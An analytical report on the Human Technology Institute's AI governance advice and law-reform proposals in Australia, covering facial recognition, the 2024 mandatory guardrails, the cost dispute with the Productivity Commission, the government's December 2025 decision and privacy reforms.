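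The redesign makes sense, since staff who face a slow approval process have a reason to use AI without asking. Similarly, Atlassian's staff completed its pre-launch review form more accurately once it was shorter and simpler. But the guide gives no figures on whether Telstra's faster council catches as many problems as the old one. Dropping duplicate checks is safe only if the other teams look for the right things. A privacy team, for instance, might confirm that customer data is stored securely but not ask what a model could infer from it.

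HTI negotiates with companies before it publishes case studies about them, and Atlassian is one of the Program's advisory partners. These case studies show what a willing company can do, but are unlikely to include the worst failures.

### Does voluntary guidance work?

Boards don't have to follow this advice. HTI's 2023 report cites research suggesting that ethics principles barely change how engineers behave and that inspection and prosecution do more for workplace safety, which is evidence against relying on goodwill. A sceptic could conclude that the companies most likely to adopt the Operating Model are already careful and need it least.

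HTI replies that principles need structures and controls behind them. This is a good answer, but an incomplete one. An engineer can forget a statement about fairness, but the insurer's payment system will reject an A$5,000 transfer even if nobody remembers the policy. That doesn't help if a company never installs the limit, or removes it when it becomes inconvenient.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which regulates banks, insurers and pension funds, already has binding standards on risk management. When it examined a group of large firms in late 2025, it found that most knew these standards applied to AI but few had "operationalised governance in practice", as the Actuaries Institute reports. General binding rules had therefore not been enough either. The workplace safety evidence would suggest that rules work when someone checks compliance, so HTI's guidance will probably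 have most effect where a regulator carries out checks.

HTI's advice reached many people. They downloaded the 2024 guides 8,000 times in the first week. If each download was by a different AICD member, about 15% of the 52,000 members downloaded a guide. If everyone downloaded all four documents in the set, the total was only about 2,000 people, or 4% of the membership, and some may not have been members. This is still a strong response for a governance guide, but downloads don't show that anyone read the documents, let alone that a board changed anything.

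The Human Technology Institute also says that the Program "catalysed action and investment" in AI governance. The support it lists is its own work, namely engagement with leaders, an informal community of practice and the advice itself, and doesn't include changes in companies. The web page for the Actuaries Institute's *AI Risk Management in the Financial Services Sector* quotes Naomi Edwards, who calls the paper "essential reading for any financial services director", but such praise doesn't settle whether the Program led companies to act. Edwards also chairs the AICD, HTI's partner on the *Director's Guide*, and is thanked for reviewing the 2026 edition.

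A better test would compare the controls of companies whose boards used the guidance with those of similar companies whose boards did not. HTI could start by asking about use of the guidance and controls in its next survey of corporate leaders. Careful boards are more likely to read the guide, so HTI would also need to ask what they changed after reading it.

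## What changes to Australian law has the institute sought, and what has the government done?

HTI has asked for a framework law on high-risk AI, a separate law on facial recognition, stronger privacy law, and regulators with enough money and power to enforce them. In 2024 the federal government proposed binding rules, or "mandatory guardrails", for high-risk AI. In December 2025 it decided to rely on existing laws, with targeted changes where these fall short, rather than pass a standalone AI act. Some narrower reforms that HTI supported have gone ahead, including a privacy rule that takes effect on 10 December 2026.

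### Regulating the use rather than the technology

HTI set out its general approach in August 2023, when the Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked how Australia should regulate AI. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Davis, Farthing and Santow 2023) argued that the law should usually focus on how people use a technology and how much harm that use could cause. A company that uses AI to study consumers' tastes before designing a product creates little risk, whereas a judge who uses an AI prediction of reoffending to decide on bail creates far more, because an error could keep someone in jail.

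They would grade risk by how severe and likely the harm is, and measure harm against rights that the law already protects. They would also divide responsibility among those who research, develop or deploy AI, so that each is responsible for the risks it is best placed to control. The vendor of the lender's scoring tool would be responsible for its design, and the lender for using it on applicants. One person can hold all three roles, such as an academic who invents a voice-recognition method, sells it as a product and uses it in their own lab.

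Davis and colleagues proposed that the government first work out how existing laws apply to AI, then fill any gaps with technology-neutral law, then fix poor enforcement, and write AI-specific law only where these steps fail. This approach reconciles two points on which HTI and Joseph Longo agree, that the law already covers AI and that it may not be enough.

Existing law has sometimes been enough. The hotel site Trivago told customers it would help them find the cheapest rates, but its algorithm favoured booking sites that paid it more per click. Customers overpaid by A$38 million, and the Federal Court imposed A$44.7 million in penalties under ordinary consumer law. In the Human Technology Institute's *The State of AI Governance in Australia Webinar* (2023), Davis gave the counterexample of a shop that records the number plates in its car park and matches them to store cards. The system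 works as intended and nobody is using it maliciously, but he thought Australian law did not really cover whether the shop should be collecting all this data.

The two messages are consistent, but one can undermine the other. HTI calls for AI regulation, and Davis said in the same webinar that corporate leaders who hear such calls assume that no regulation exists.

### A model law for facial recognition

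HTI treats facial recognition as an exception to technology-neutral law, because cameras can identify people from a distance without their knowledge. Its most detailed legal proposal is the outline of a bill by Davis, Perry and Santow (2022), in *Facial Recognition Technology*. Anyone who develops or uses the technology in Australia would first have to assess five factors:

- **Place.** A supermarket or public street is riskier than a private home.
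- **Function.** Checking one face against one record is the least risky. Searching for a face among many is riskier, and inferring someone's emotions, health or behaviour is the riskiest.
- **Performance.** This includes whether the system makes more errors for some groups than for others.
- **Decisions.** The risk rises if the output feeds a decision that significantly affects someone, especially an automated one.
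- **Consent.** The question is whether people can freely agree or refuse beforehand.

Each factor receives a rating of moderate, significant or extreme. The worst rating normally sets the overall risk level, much as the highest score decides in HTI's later form for financial firms. The duties build up with the level:

| Risk level | Main rules |
|---|---|
| Base | Complete and publish an impact assessment, follow a technical standard, obtain consent, and usually offer another way to get the service |
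| Elevated | All of the above, plus human review of significant decisions, staff training, and a duty of care that lets affected people sue |
| High | Prohibited, with exceptions for uses the regulator authorises, for police and security agencies under special rules, and for genuine academic research |

A bank app that lets customers log in with their face instead of a password would probably be base level, if it is accurate. A supermarket that scans shoppers to find known shoplifters would start at high risk because it operates in a public place, even if it puts up signs. The supermarket could not use the police exception, so it would have to ask the regulator for authorisation or show that its safeguards justified a lower rating. An app that reads facial expressions for a blind person would also start at high risk, but Davis and colleagues give it as an example of something the regulator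 might authorise.

Police could use high-risk systems only to investigate serious crimes, identify the dead or, in limited cases, find missing people. To scan members of the public live or routinely, they would need a "face warrant" from a judge or similar independent authority. Courts could not accept a facial match as the only proof of identity in a criminal case.

Companies would assess their own level of risk under this law, and a careless one could set it too low. The regulator could audit the assessment and substitute its own rating, and affected people could complain, but audits and complaints would take staff and money to handle. The model law also leaves a lot to the regulator's judgement. Because it counts every publicly accessible space as extreme, nearly all facial recognition in shops and streets would be unlawful unless the regulator accepted the safeguards.

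In *Australia needs dedicated facial recognition technology law*, the Human Rights Law Centre urged the Attorney-General to use the model as a starting point. The Australian Human Rights Commission supports the model in principle and wants a moratorium on high-risk uses until Parliament passes a specific law. Both organisations have links to the report, as a lawyer from the centre sat on its expert group and Santow used to work at the commission. No Australian parliament appears to have enacted the model.

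### The 2024 guardrails

On 5 September 2024 the government released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which HTI helped to develop, together with a proposal to make very similar rules binding for high-risk AI. HTI welcomed both in Human Technology Institute's *Australia must seize the momentum for AI reform* (2024). The voluntary standard had ten guardrails:

1. Set up accountability for AI.
2. Manage its risks.
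3. Protect systems and govern data.
4. Test systems and monitor them in use.
5. Keep meaningful human control.
6. Tell people when they are dealing with AI.
7. Let affected people challenge outcomes.
8. Share information along the supply chain.
9. Keep records that outsiders can check.
10. Engage stakeholders.

The proposed mandatory guardrails replaced the last voluntary guardrail with an assessment to certify compliance. An expert group helped the department develop the proposal, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024). Santow was a member, so he was advising the government on a proposal that HTI also commented on. The consultation lasted a month, and the government had published 275 submissions by mid-October, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024).

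In HTI's own submission, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, Farthing, Perry and colleagues (2024) formally took no view on the government's overall mix of reforms and offered to improve the plan it seemed to have chosen. But they also wrote that changes to existing laws would not be enough on their own, so they fairly clearly preferred reforms that went further.

Farthing and colleagues wanted the law to define high-risk AI by weighing several factors, including benefits, rather than by listing sectors. If all AI in healthcare counted as high-risk, a tool that manages a hospital's stationery would face pointless duties. A supermarket tool that secretly matches shoppers' faces to their social media profiles might avoid those duties because supermarkets seem harmless. Weighing factors handles both cases better but gives companies less certainty, so they proposed that companies could ask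 a regulator to review their assessment of whether a system is high-risk.

They proposed two more guardrails. One would require a plan for shutting a system down safely. The other would require government agencies to consult the people a high-risk system affects. They also asked the government to consider a similar duty for companies.

When AI harms someone, the deployer would be liable unless it showed that someone else, such as the developer, was responsible. The injured person would not have to work out which company in a long supply chain had caused the problem. This rule might add little for the women whom the lender's tool rejected, since discrimination law already gives them a claim against the lender. It would help more where the law is less clear. Farthing and colleagues point to the defences in consumer law, which are hard to apply when an AI product's defect appears only after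 the sale.

HTI wanted a regulator to enforce the guardrails, along with a "piggy-back" provision. Someone who already had a legal claim could use a company's breach of the guardrails to support it, but could not sue over the breach alone. If a lender never tested its tool on women, for example, rejected applicants could rely on that failure in their discrimination case. HTI had reservations about a new right to sue because the guardrails are about process, and a company might skip a test without harming anyone. That limit seems sensible, though applicants would still need a way to find out that the lender had skipped the test.

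The government set out three ways to write the guardrails into law: amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law for other laws to build on, or pass a single AI act. HTI accepted either a framework law or an AI act, and the Australian Human Rights Commission preferred an AI act. In November 2024, a Senate committee on adopting AI also recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses.

Two foreign proposals that HTI used as models have since failed. HTI preferred Canada's draft AI law to the European Union's as a model for an AI act, but the Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025. As a precedent for its presumption, HTI cited a proposed European directive on AI liability, which the European Commission withdrew the same year. This doesn't show that the ideas are bad, but HTI can no longer present them as the direction other countries are taking.

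### The dispute over costs

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, made the main case against the guardrails in August 2025. The interim version of its *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years and warned that poorly designed regulation "could stifle AI investment without improving outcomes". If existing law already covers a harm, a second set of rules makes companies pay again to prove much the same thing. The commission wanted the government to pause the guardrails while it looked for gaps in existing law.

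Industry views were mixed. The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) supported clear, risk-based regulation, provided it stayed flexible enough to allow innovation.

Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025), in *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, replied that the Commission had counted AI's benefits without making a comparable estimate of its harms, and questioned who would benefit. The Commission put the gain at A$4,300 per person, roughly A$116 billion divided by Australia's 27 million people. This is an average, so it doesn't show whether a clerk who loses her job to AI gains anything.

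Their figures for harm are not very strong evidence for guardrails either. Australians lost just over A$2 billion to scams in 2024, and reported losses rose by more than 25% in early 2025, which one report attributed to AI. Davis and colleagues therefore suggest that AI could cost Australians about A$500 million a year in extra scam losses. This assumes that AI caused the whole increase, and criminals would ignore the guardrails anyway.

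HTI's other main example is Robodebt, an automated government scheme that claimed false debts from welfare recipients. The government expected it to save A$1.7 billion over five years but has agreed to pay out A$2.4 billion. HTI acknowledges that Robodebt used a crude algorithm rather than AI. The scheme was also already unlawful at the time, so it is better evidence of weak enforcement than of missing rules. The same is true of an audit that found 43 AI models in use at the tax office, 74% of them without a completed data ethics assessment.

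HTI also argues that regulation would help productivity, because companies delay investment when they don't know what the rules will be. Its research with the e61 Institute, an economic research body, concluded that HTI's preferred approach was the best for productivity, though HTI's involvement makes this weaker evidence than an independent study would be. A firm decision not to pass an AI act also gives companies some certainty, which partly undercuts HTI's argument, but it leaves unclear who is liable when a vendor's model fails, which a framework law could settle.

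HTI also gives low public trust in AI as a reason for law reform. In research it cited in 2023, only 34% of Australians were willing to trust AI systems and 35% thought current safeguards were adequate. HTI expects people to accept AI more readily if the law protects them. That is plausible, but low trust has not stopped companies from adopting AI. HTI's own surveys found that corporate use rose quickly without guardrails.

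Other supporters of reform put more weight on the law's ability to prevent harm. A University of Technology Sydney (2024) article argued that some features of AI limit how well existing laws can do this. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, the academics Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) considered both the laws and the systems for enforcing them unfit for purpose. Australians also get less protection from foreign laws than they used to. Global companies once applied European rules everywhere, but Meta did not offer Australians the option it gave Europeans to opt out of having their data train its AI, because no Australian law required it.

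HTI seems to have the better argument on timing. The Commission wanted a comprehensive search for gaps in the law before any guardrails. Davis and colleagues called a review of the entire law "Herculean" and proposed a quick review of only the most serious risks, alongside work on the guardrails. They warned that governments that wait tend to legislate badly after a crisis. But neither side has measured whether guardrails would prevent enough harm to justify the burden they impose.

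### What the government chose

In October 2025 the government replaced the ten voluntary guardrails with six practices, known as the AI6. Under the AI6, organisations should decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The shorter list is easier for a small business to use, but the right to challenge an outcome, which matters most to someone an AI system has rejected, no longer has its own heading. The AI6 is still voluntary, so HTI's doubts about ethics principles also apply to it.

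The National AI Plan followed in December 2025. The government chose to rely on existing laws and regulators, leaving room for targeted reform, and did not proceed with the mandatory guardrails. The final version of the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) is dated 10 December, shortly after the plan came out.

HTI has always wanted technology-neutral law to come first, and the government agrees, although it has rejected an AI act. They differ over whether such law is enough. Without a framework law, Australia has no common definition of high-risk AI, no general duty to test it and no presumption about who is liable. Davis and colleagues had warned that separate reforms could produce inconsistent definitions and overlapping duties, which would raise costs for business.

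The government has also set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems, watch for new risks and advise regulators. This covers some of the work HTI proposed in 2023 for an independent AI Commissioner. Two of the people who wrote the submission had first suggested a commissioner while at the Australian Human Rights Commission. The commissioner would also have advised businesses and coordinated policy between governments. Neither body would enforce the law, so existing regulators still need the extra resources HTI has asked for.

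### Privacy and automated decisions

HTI has had more success with narrower reforms. HTI's *Our recent policy submissions* records its support for the aims of a New South Wales bill on digital work systems, and the state now has a specific safety duty for work that such systems allocate. HTI also wanted amendments to deal better with workplace surveillance and a wider review of the surveillance laws.

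HTI supports the privacy law changes that the Attorney-General's Department recommended after a long review. They include a test of whether a company's handling of personal information is "fair and reasonable", which would protect people who click "agree" without reading the terms. The Productivity Commission's interim report proposed an alternative way for companies to comply with privacy law. The Human Technology Institute (2025) called this "untested and uncertain" and said it appeared to weaken protection. HTI agreed with the Commission that relying on consent works badly, but saw no reason to start again when the government had already accepted most of the department's proposals.

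Parliament passed a first set of privacy reforms in 2024. HTI welcomed the bill as a first step but said much more was needed. The reforms include the disclosure rule that starts on 10 December 2026. It covers computer programs that use personal information to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. Organisations must describe the kinds of information and decisions involved. The rule applies to conventional software as well as AI, so it is technology-neutral, as HTI prefers.

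The lender would have to disclose its scoring tool under this rule. A woman it rejected could learn from the policy that software helps assess applications, but the rule doesn't entitle her to an explanation of her result or a human review. Most small businesses are exempt from the Privacy Act and will not have to disclose anything.

HTI's latest campaign is about decisions by government. In June 2026 it responded to a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for disabled people. HTI objected to the "unprecedented scope" of the automated decisions the bill would allow, and warned that the bill could lead to another Robodebt. HTI asked for stronger legal safeguards, human oversight and a meaningful right to have decisions reviewed.
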